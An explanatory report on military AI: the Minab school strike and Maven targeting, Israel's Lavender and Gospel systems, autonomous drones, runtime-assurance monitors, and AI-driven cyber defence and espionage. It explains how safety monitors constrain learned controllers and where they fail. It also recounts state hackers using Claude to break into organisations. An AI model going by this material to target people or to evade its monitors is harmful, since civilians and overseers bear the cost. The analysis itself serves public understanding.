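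The report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it, saying the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Centcom has denied striking in or near Lamerd, according to Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026). On Minab, Centcom's commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the inquiry had linked the impact to a US strike, and that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Satellite images are consistent with there being a base, but they show walls separating the school from it.

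By early March a preliminary US review had found a "targeting error" (Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published it.

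The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of completion. In early November the Senate had not yet voted on its own version of the bill, and one analyst expected the final law to slip to early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone. Even if the requirement becomes law, the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as continuing.

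Without the report, it is unclear who approved the strike, who looked at the site in the final days, and why the 2019 note never reached the main database. Nobody has established that software chose the school by itself. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets, and Cooper says that people decide what to attack. Both can be true, because a person can formally approve a target that software placed near the top of a list.

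The role of any language model is also unknown. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven, but no public account shows whether any of them concerned Minab. If Claude summarised only the main database, it would have repeated the old classification, but with access to the 2019 note as well, it might have been the only system or person to connect the two.

### The cuts to civilian-harm teams

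In August 2021 a US strike cell in Qatar followed the car of an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, around Kabul and mistook him for a terrorist. A missile killed him, two other men and seven children, as Janes recounts. The Biden administration responded by building up teams across the Pentagon to prevent such harm. They map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be at a target, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. ProPublica describes the frustration of Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who advised the programme and thought the military was at last taking the problem seriously.

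Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that several lost roughly 90 percent of their staff and were left with fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because they lacked staff and partly because commanders chose not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory.

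Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether a review would have flagged the problem, and one that relied on the same records could also have missed the school. But people mapping a target's surroundings tend to look at recent images and local listings, so the teams had a better chance than most of finding it. A team of ten could not have examined all the first day's targets in depth, but it could have started with those in towns.

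In October 2026, Centcom held a symposium with technical experts and foreign allies on reducing civilian harm. A spokesman described such meetings as normal practice. Centcom's decision on whether to rebuild its team will be a better test of its intentions.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Reporters have described two Israeli systems in more detail than Maven, including an error rate for one of them. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people. Public information about both comes mainly from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of their accounts.

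The Israeli military's Gospel system combines intelligence such as drone footage and intercepted communications, and passes recommended targets to an analyst, according to *'The Gospel'*, a 2023 Guardian investigation by Harry Davies, Bethan McKernan and Dan Sabbagh. The military says it aims for the system's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. About half of the system's targets were attacked. There is no public figure for how often its recommendations are wrong or how long analysts spend on them.

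*'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on the accounts of six intelligence officers. By their account, the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known militants and searched for similar ones in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave each person a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a chat group with a known militant could raise the rating, as could frequent changes of phone or address. Early in the war, the software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

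Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to an armed group. Those at risk of being wrongly listed included police, militants' relatives, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. The officers also said the number of targets depended on where commanders set the threshold. Lowering it would add people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate in the original sample would no longer apply.

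One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant during the first weeks of the war, and often struck targets at home. This policy probably killed more bystanders than Lavender's errors did, because it applied even when the software was right. But Lavender's long list let the army apply the policy to far more people than it otherwise could have.

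The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently and follow the law. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by their links to militants can serve as a target list if officers treat it as one. The more important issue is whether analysts examined each target independently in practice, which can't be determined from the written rules. Six officers described a 20-second check, but their accounts cannot show how common it was. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file could resolve this, but the military has not published them.

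### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

"Precise" can mean that a weapon lands where its operators aimed it, or that they aimed it at the right thing. The Minab strike and the strike on Ahmadi's car were precise only in the first sense. The New York Times traced many civilian deaths in America's air wars to flawed intelligence, though President Barack Obama had called the campaign against Islamic State "the most precise air campaign in history". Better guidance does not prevent intelligence errors, so once weapons reliably hit their aim points, wrong identifications make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

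AI could reduce these too. Software can compare every target with last week's satellite image and search local listings in Persian, applying the same checks to the thousandth target as to the first. It can also find a smaller bomb that would be sufficient. A well-designed check might have caught the mistake in Minab, as Albergotti argues, and Palantir's new function suggests that the company agrees.

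But the claim that AI has already made American strikes more precise is plausible only for some kinds of target, and it has not been proven for any. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can be safer overall despite some terrible accidents. Researchers can test this for cars by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers. A similar test for strikes would require the Pentagon to publish how many targets turned out to be wrong and how many civilians died per strike, with and without tools like Maven and for similar kinds of target. The Pentagon has not published those figures.

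### Whether more strikes mean more harm

Critics fear that AI raises the total harm even if it improves each decision, because it lets armed forces strike many more targets. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day and 2 percent of them are wrong. If new software lets it strike 400 a day and halves the error rate to 1 percent, the number of wrong targets still doubles, from two a day to four.

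The daily figure is misleading, however, if there are only 4,000 targets to strike. The campaign then lasts 40 days and hits 80 wrong targets at the old pace, compared with ten days and 40 wrong targets with the software. AI therefore reduces this kind of harm if it helps an army finish a fixed list sooner, but can increase it if the army adds targets to use the extra capacity.

The Israeli evidence suggests that the list of targets has grown. According to the Guardian's investigation, Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or at most about 120 a day. Much of this increase reflects a change in Israel's aims after the attack of 7 October, which AI cannot explain. But by Kochavi's figures, the old methods could not have supplied hundreds of targets a day.

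The error rate is also likely to rise as a target list grows, because analysts usually begin with the targets they know best, such as headquarters and large bases. Later additions tend to be less important and harder to identify.

In Iran, the political order for a massive opening attack came first, and Maven made the attack easier to carry out. The school was on an old list and might have been struck in a slower campaign too. Defenders of fast targeting can also argue that destroying a missile launcher an hour earlier may save the people its next missile would have killed. A fair comparison would include those lives, but nobody has published an estimate of them for Iran.

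Commanders can also choose to spend some of the time that software saves on checking targets. Suppose planning a target used to take three hours and now takes five minutes. If staff spent another 20 minutes checking a recent image and local listings and calling someone who knows the town, planning would still be about seven times faster. The officers preparing for 28 February had orders that left little room for such checks, and their software had already put the school on the list.

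## Vehicles and weapons that act without continuous control

The Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to fixed coordinates without anyone steering them. A small drone that attacks a moving vehicle has usually needed a pilot to watch its video and steer it by radio until impact. Armed forces want software to take over part of this work because the radio link often fails or delivers the pilot's commands too late.

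A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres in half a second, so a command that arrives half a second late can make it miss a truck. Delays in Ukraine can reach two to three seconds, enough for the drone to fly 60 to 90 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews.

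Jammers are the bigger problem. They flood the drone's frequencies with noise, and the small ones that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone approaching at 30 metres a second therefore loses contact for its last seven to ten seconds. Hills also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. According to CSIS, the American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when jamming was rare in Iraq and Afghanistan. The X2 could not switch frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 it lost contact with its pilots so often that the company's reputation suffered.

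Jamming has much less effect on a drone that can finish its flight on its own. Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukraine's drones by mid-2026, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

### What software can take over

Autonomy covers four functions, and a drone can have any of them without the others.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still does | Typical failure |
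|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Works out the drone's position and flies a route | Chooses the destination | The drone gets lost or hits an obstacle |
| Following a chosen target | Keeps the target in view and steers towards it | Picks the target | The software switches to a similar object nearby |
| Choosing targets | Searches an area and selects what to attack | Sets the area and the kind of target | The drone attacks civilians or its own side |
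| Coordinating a group | Divides tasks among several drones | Sets the group's task | Drones duplicate work or all make the same error |

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that follows a truck its pilot picked does not meet this definition, even if nobody can call it back after the link fails. A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to fixed coordinates does not meet it either. Janes reports that, according to a Russian security source quoted by the news agency Tass, most of Ukraine's long-range drones fly such pre-programmed routes.

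An uncrewed machine may have no autonomy. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. But in a December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people steered the robots by remote control. Navigation software has more difficulty on the ground than in the air because of ditches, rubble and mud. In December 2026 a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls a world first.

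### The control loop

Many times a second, an autonomous machine senses its surroundings, estimates where it and other objects are, plans its next movement, and acts. A reconnaissance drone flying home without satellite navigation can fail at any of these steps.

Sensing fails when fog or low sun blinds the camera, or when an enemy transmitter imitates satellite signals and produces a false position. Estimation errors build up with distance. A drone that estimates its movement by comparing successive camera images, with an error of 2 percent, will be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres. It can correct this by recognising landmarks. Ukrainian drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that updates its position when it recognises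 a crossroads. This method can fail after fresh snow or when two crossroads look alike.

Planning depends on the drone's estimate of its surroundings, so the drone may fly into a power line that its camera missed. The last step, acting, fails when a gust is too strong for the motors or a cold battery delivers too little power.

Repeating the loop corrects some of these errors. At 50 loops a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second moves only 0.6 metres between corrections, so it can undo the effect of a gust almost at once. However, repetition does not correct an error in the drone's estimate of its position. If that estimate is 200 metres off, the drone will steadily follow a course 200 metres from the intended one.

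Software that follows a target marked by a pilot cannot catch the pilot's mistake if he marks the wrong one. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. A pilot marked a moving car on the screen and took his hands off the controls. For half an hour the drone closed in on the car whatever the driver did, and the pilot steered it away just before each impact. When he turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the software offered the van as a target too. The test conditions were easy, with daylight, a single car, and no trees or power lines in the way.

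### Runtime assurance

Engineers can prevent a learned controller from making certain dangerous moves without understanding how it works. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor tracks the machine and switches control to a backup before the machine crosses a limit. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives two reasons why this is easier than verifying the learned controller. The backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the mission, and predicting whether an aircraft will be safe for the next few seconds is much simpler than flying it to its destination. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the automatic ground-collision system on fighters as its example. When that system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

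A monitor that keeps a drone at least 30 metres above the ground must allow for the distance the drone needs to stop descending, which is *v*²/(2*a*) at a descent rate *v* and a braking rate *a*. If the drone is descending at 10 metres a second and the backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres, plus another 5 if the backup takes half a second to respond. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at 45 metres, whatever the AI controller is commanding. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the drone. If a weak battery halves the braking rate, for example, the drone will need 25 metres to stop and will sink to 20 metres above the ground.

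Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version that takes over gradually. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) · *pilot* + λ · *backup*, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup flew it from now on, and β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. With a β of 0.1 per metre, the backup has less than 1 percent of the control when the margin is 50 metres, 37 percent at 10 metres and all of it at zero.

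In September 2024, this system flew on a modified F-16 in 14 tests, with a level turn as the backup. The pilot tried to break altitude limits, enter closed airspace and turn too hard. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the airspace boundary, but it bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth. It also exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because its response was more complex than the model assumed. The model also ignores wind. The system supervised a human pilot in these tests, although the method is also meant for AI. Fourteen clean tests alone would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 percent, so most of the confidence in the system has to come from the mathematical proof, which holds only if the model is accurate enough.

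### Why a monitor cannot judge targets

Runtime assurance works for altitude because an instrument measures height, physics predicts the next few seconds, and climbing is nearly always safe. Whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends on what it is, who is using it, who is nearby and what an attack would achieve, and no instrument measures these things. A monitor that has to recognise a school bus needs a classifier at least as good as the one it is checking, and if engineers trained both on similar images, both may make the same mistake. A second classifier can still be useful, but engineers cannot verify it the way they can verify a simple program.

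If a drone's backup is to break off its attack, people on the ground are usually safe as long as it can land or crash somewhere empty. But an interceptor that breaks off may let an armed drone continue to a city.

A monitor can enforce substitutes for legal limits, such as keeping a weapon inside an area on a map or forbidding attacks after a set time. These substitutes are useful, but someone has to draw the map correctly. In Minab, a forbidden zone around the school would have protected it only if staff had known it was a school.

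### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely repeated figure is that AI guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, not from a trial. A Ukrainian official had already predicted hit rates of about 80 percent with AI in 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Other figures come from sellers. The maker of one guidance module told UNITED24 Media that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more money. DroneXL (2026) traces a hit rate of "over 70%" for the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's venture, to a sales pamphlet.

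CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence. On average, a unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The size of the gain depends on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. CSIS puts highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent without AI guidance, so 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their rate, while a beginner's rate might rise eightfold. Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right if skilled pilots do better with a good link and software does better without one.

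The hit rate also depends on whether it is calculated per launch or per marked target. If half of all drones launched get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 75 percent of those hit it, the rate is 75 percent per marked target but about 38 percent per launch.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the best public trial. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, so a pass is weak evidence of any one company's accuracy. But if all seven companies' drones hit only half the time, there would be only about a 6 percent chance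 of six or more passing, so as a group they were probably more accurate than that. The ministry does not explain why the seventh failed, and it does not mention any jamming, decoys or civilian traffic in the test. It also reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year, but this could simply mean that units launched ten times as many of these drones.

In an attack near the village of Borysivka that a New York Times reporter watched, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones. A Bumblebee then lost its link during its dive, continued on its own and exploded against the wall of the warehouse its pilot had chosen. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside, but the pilot expected the Russian drone team to move.

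### Weapons that choose their own targets

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters attacked on their own in a "Terminator mode". Pilots who later flew other drones over the area concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. If the account is true, the quadcopters could kill without supervision, but the test does not show how well they distinguished soldiers from other people, because Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything will be dead" suggests that the launch area was meant to contain only enemies.

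Weapons that can find, select and attack targets alone seem to have become more common since March 2025, when CSIS found none on the battlefield. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. By May 2026 Ukraine could send Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets they found there, a Janes analyst said in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia also has designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, but that alone does not show that software chose what they hit.

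### Uncrewed combat aircraft and swarms

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's Fury, fired a missile for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The missile carried no warhead and the target was simulated. General Atomics' rival aircraft fired its first missile in November, and Turkey and Australia have carried out similar tests (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

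EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports the Air Force's statement that these jets will not use weapons autonomously, but also says that they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person orders the shot and software performs the steps. The firing tested the aircraft, the missile and the data link, but because the target was digital, it could not show whether the software would recognise a real enemy aircraft.

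There is less evidence on swarms, which are groups of drones that divide up a task and adapt to one another's actions. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. Later that year, The New York Times described an app that lets pilots pass control of drones to one another and arrange closely timed attacks, though people still do most of the coordination. Ukrainian forces have also tried small groups whose software determines when each drone acts, based on factors such as distance and remaining battery. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial drew many applications, which indicate commercial interest but not how well the swarms perform.

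Adding drones to a swarm helps less than it seems to. If five drones run the same model and a camouflage net fools it, all five will miss the vehicle underneath. Jammers can also cut the links the drones need to coordinate.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to put its scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He argued that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, not for any one type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The preparatory effort is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. (France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare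 Command*.)

Vincent obtained a one-page memo dated 30 November that sets the timetable. The project was to send the forces guidance on implementation and careers in robotics by 4 December. It must discuss new powers with Congress by the end of the year and propose a commander to the president by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs.

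The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The memo adds that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, but that he can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. That could speed up testing, but officers under pressure to field drones would also judge whether the drones work. The Pentagon's independent test office, meanwhile, has fewer people to check them.

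A day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered a command of its own, and it wants to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing systems, among others, by fiscal year 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

### Whether software should choose targets

The first argument against letting weapons act alone is their error rate. About two-thirds of the flags from the drone classifier in the earlier example were wrong. Analysts would reject most of those, but a weapon acting alone would treat them all as targets. Civilian and military trucks are even harder to tell apart.

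Accuracy can also drop sharply in a new place, as it did in the radar tests, and every drone running the same model will then make the same mistakes. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could cause a drone to attack friendly forces or civilians. Anthropic also cited its models' failure modes when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, although drones mostly run far smaller models than Claude.

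Supporters of autonomy reply that people also make terrible errors, and that some attacks come too fast for people to respond. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). At 550 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 76 metres during a half-second delay and covers 10 kilometres in 65 seconds. Ukraine has attacked a Shahed drone with an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process. An operator clicks on the target, and the software flies the interceptor to it. AI-assisted interceptors destroyed dozens of Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times article that JL (2026) reposted.

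But most of this gain comes from automating the pursuit, and a person still chooses each target. If checking a target and clicking on it takes ten seconds, one operator can assign six interceptors in 65 seconds, and five operators can deal with 30 incoming drones. If 200 arrived within the same minute, the defenders would need more than 30 operators, and the time spent choosing targets would limit how many drones they could intercept. A commander could then authorise the software to attack anything that looks like a Shahed in one part of the sky for a few minutes. The risk is fairly low because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022 and a mistaken interception will usually destroy a friendly drone, though wreckage can still fall on houses.

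The argument from jamming is harder to answer. If a drone loses contact long before it reaches a supply road, no operator can choose among the trucks there. Either software chooses, or the drone can attack only fixed sites and the convoys get through. That would seriously hurt an outnumbered army, and Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones in large numbers or risk defeat. Commanders can limit the danger to civilians by sending such drones only to roads that civilians no longer use. But they have to judge this before launch, and a bus can turn onto the road while the drone is on its way.

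## AI in military cyber operations

Armed forces use AI to defend their own networks, which hold target lists, maintenance records and war plans, and to spy on or attack other people's networks. They also have to protect the AI systems themselves. A drone that finishes its flight without a radio link is hard to jam, but an enemy who breaks into its manufacturer's network can steal its software or alter the next update.

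### Watching for intruders

US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents that do the jobs of its analysts, data engineers and other specialists. Seventeen groups of these agents scan the Defense Department's network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes other software that searches network records to answer a soldier's plain-language question and drafts a briefing for the commander.

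For now, people check all the agents' work. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. No agent may accept a risk on the command's behalf. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, though this figure, too, measures only speed.

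The Army next wants agents that respond to attacks as well as detect them. It chose two companies from 108 submissions for this work, called Project Griffin, but has not decided which responses to allow, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The Army's monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time. A prototype's detection rate was 87 percent in 2025, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when software responds to alarms automatically.

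Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A system that detects 90 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If an agent disconnects the computer behind every flagged event, it could cut off about 1,000 working computers a day, and an enemy who learned what triggers the agent could make it disconnect more. The Army could limit the damage by letting agents take only small steps that a person can quickly reverse, such as isolating one office laptop.

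### From a flaw to an installed repair

Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, an error in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. If a language model reads the code of a logistics program and reports such a flaw, an engineer first has to reproduce it, because some reports describe flaws that don't exist. Security staff then judge how serious it is and tell the program's maintainers privately. The maintainers, with or without AI, write, test and release a repair, called a patch. Finally, every organisation that uses the program has to install the patch. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* describes much the same steps and notes that each still needs people.

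A patch can close one route to a flaw but leave another open, or break something that used to work. Releasing a patch can also increase the risk to units that haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than later steps such as repair. Suppose a department has 900 confirmed flaws and can repair 40 a week. If no new flaws are added, clearing the list takes 22.5 weeks, and the average flaw waits about 11. A better model for finding flaws would not shorten these times, and if it added 60 confirmed flaws a week, the list would grow by 20 a week.

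Repairing the worst flaws first helps. If 90 of the 900 are critical, engineers can repair those in just over two weeks. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that Microsoft has done this with flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found. But the model can also combine flaws, so one that engineers rated as minor and left for later may become part of a serious attack.

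Anthropic has reported flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers are known to have patched them. By May 2026, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to the software security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. Over those 23 weeks, the company reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. Maintainers may have made some repairs that Anthropic doesn't know about, and the newest reports had been open for only a few days. But even if the true repair rate was three times as high, the number of unpatched flaws more than doubled.

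### What AI can find and repair

The best controlled test of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA concluded in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched 54 million lines of code from real programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws, or 86 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They repaired 43, or 68 percent of the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. Teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

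These results combine what all the systems found, so a buyer of any one system should expect it to find fewer flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, CyberScoop reported. The failure to repair the C flaws is a bad sign for armed forces, because much of the software inside machines is in C.

Models have improved a lot since. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). A month later, Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and servers. The search took two days, cost about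 $20,000 and found several dozen other problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to the model because it also writes working code to exploit the flaws it finds.

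The Defense Department no longer uses Anthropic's products, so its defenders need similar tools from someone else. A joint task force of Cyber Command, which runs US military cyber operations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) is working out how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Task Force Lexington has avoided the leading commercial models, partly to save money. Cheaper models may be good enough for writing reports and sorting records, but a defender who searches for flaws with a weaker model than the attacker's will miss some that the attacker finds.

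### Outages after urgent patches

Companies and agencies now receive far more patches than they used to. Microsoft's monthly release fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws across all software had been published in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The research group Epoch AI thinks the increase is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, though there may be other causes.

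Installing patches in a hurry can take a network down. AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert in October told organisations to patch them urgently. On 17 November an internal NSA network for classified information went offline during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after patching and that this was what had happened at the NSA, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

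Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had outages within about a week, but urgent patching does not explain them all. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not involved. The FAA's outage began with a router that a contractor installed while replacing old cables, Observer reports. The government found no sign that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them.

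A network's operators can reduce the risk from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first. If the patch would crash 5 percent of a unit's 1,000 computers, installing it on 50 of them and waiting a day gives a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one crash, but leaves the other 950 exposed for an extra day. Testing is usually worth the delay, but some military systems are one of a kind, and their operators have no spare on which to try the patch. They may reasonably leave an air-defence network unpatched during a raid, if the flaw is hard to reach, and patch it the next morning.

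### Spying and attacking through networks

AI can do much of the work of an intrusion, such as mapping a network, looking for weaknesses, writing code and sorting stolen files. Cyber Command asked for $138 million for its AI programme in fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million the year before. Jamison (2026) reports in *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations* that the money would fund both offence and defence, including mission planning, target development and malware analysis. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank says the Army's AI agents also help to "attack the network", with a person checking their work. Harris and Cho (2026) note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for cyber operations before the ban on Anthropic.

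These sources describe budgets and roles but not how well AI performed in any American attack. More is public about foreign operations, because AI companies have caught some of their own users carrying them out. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored.

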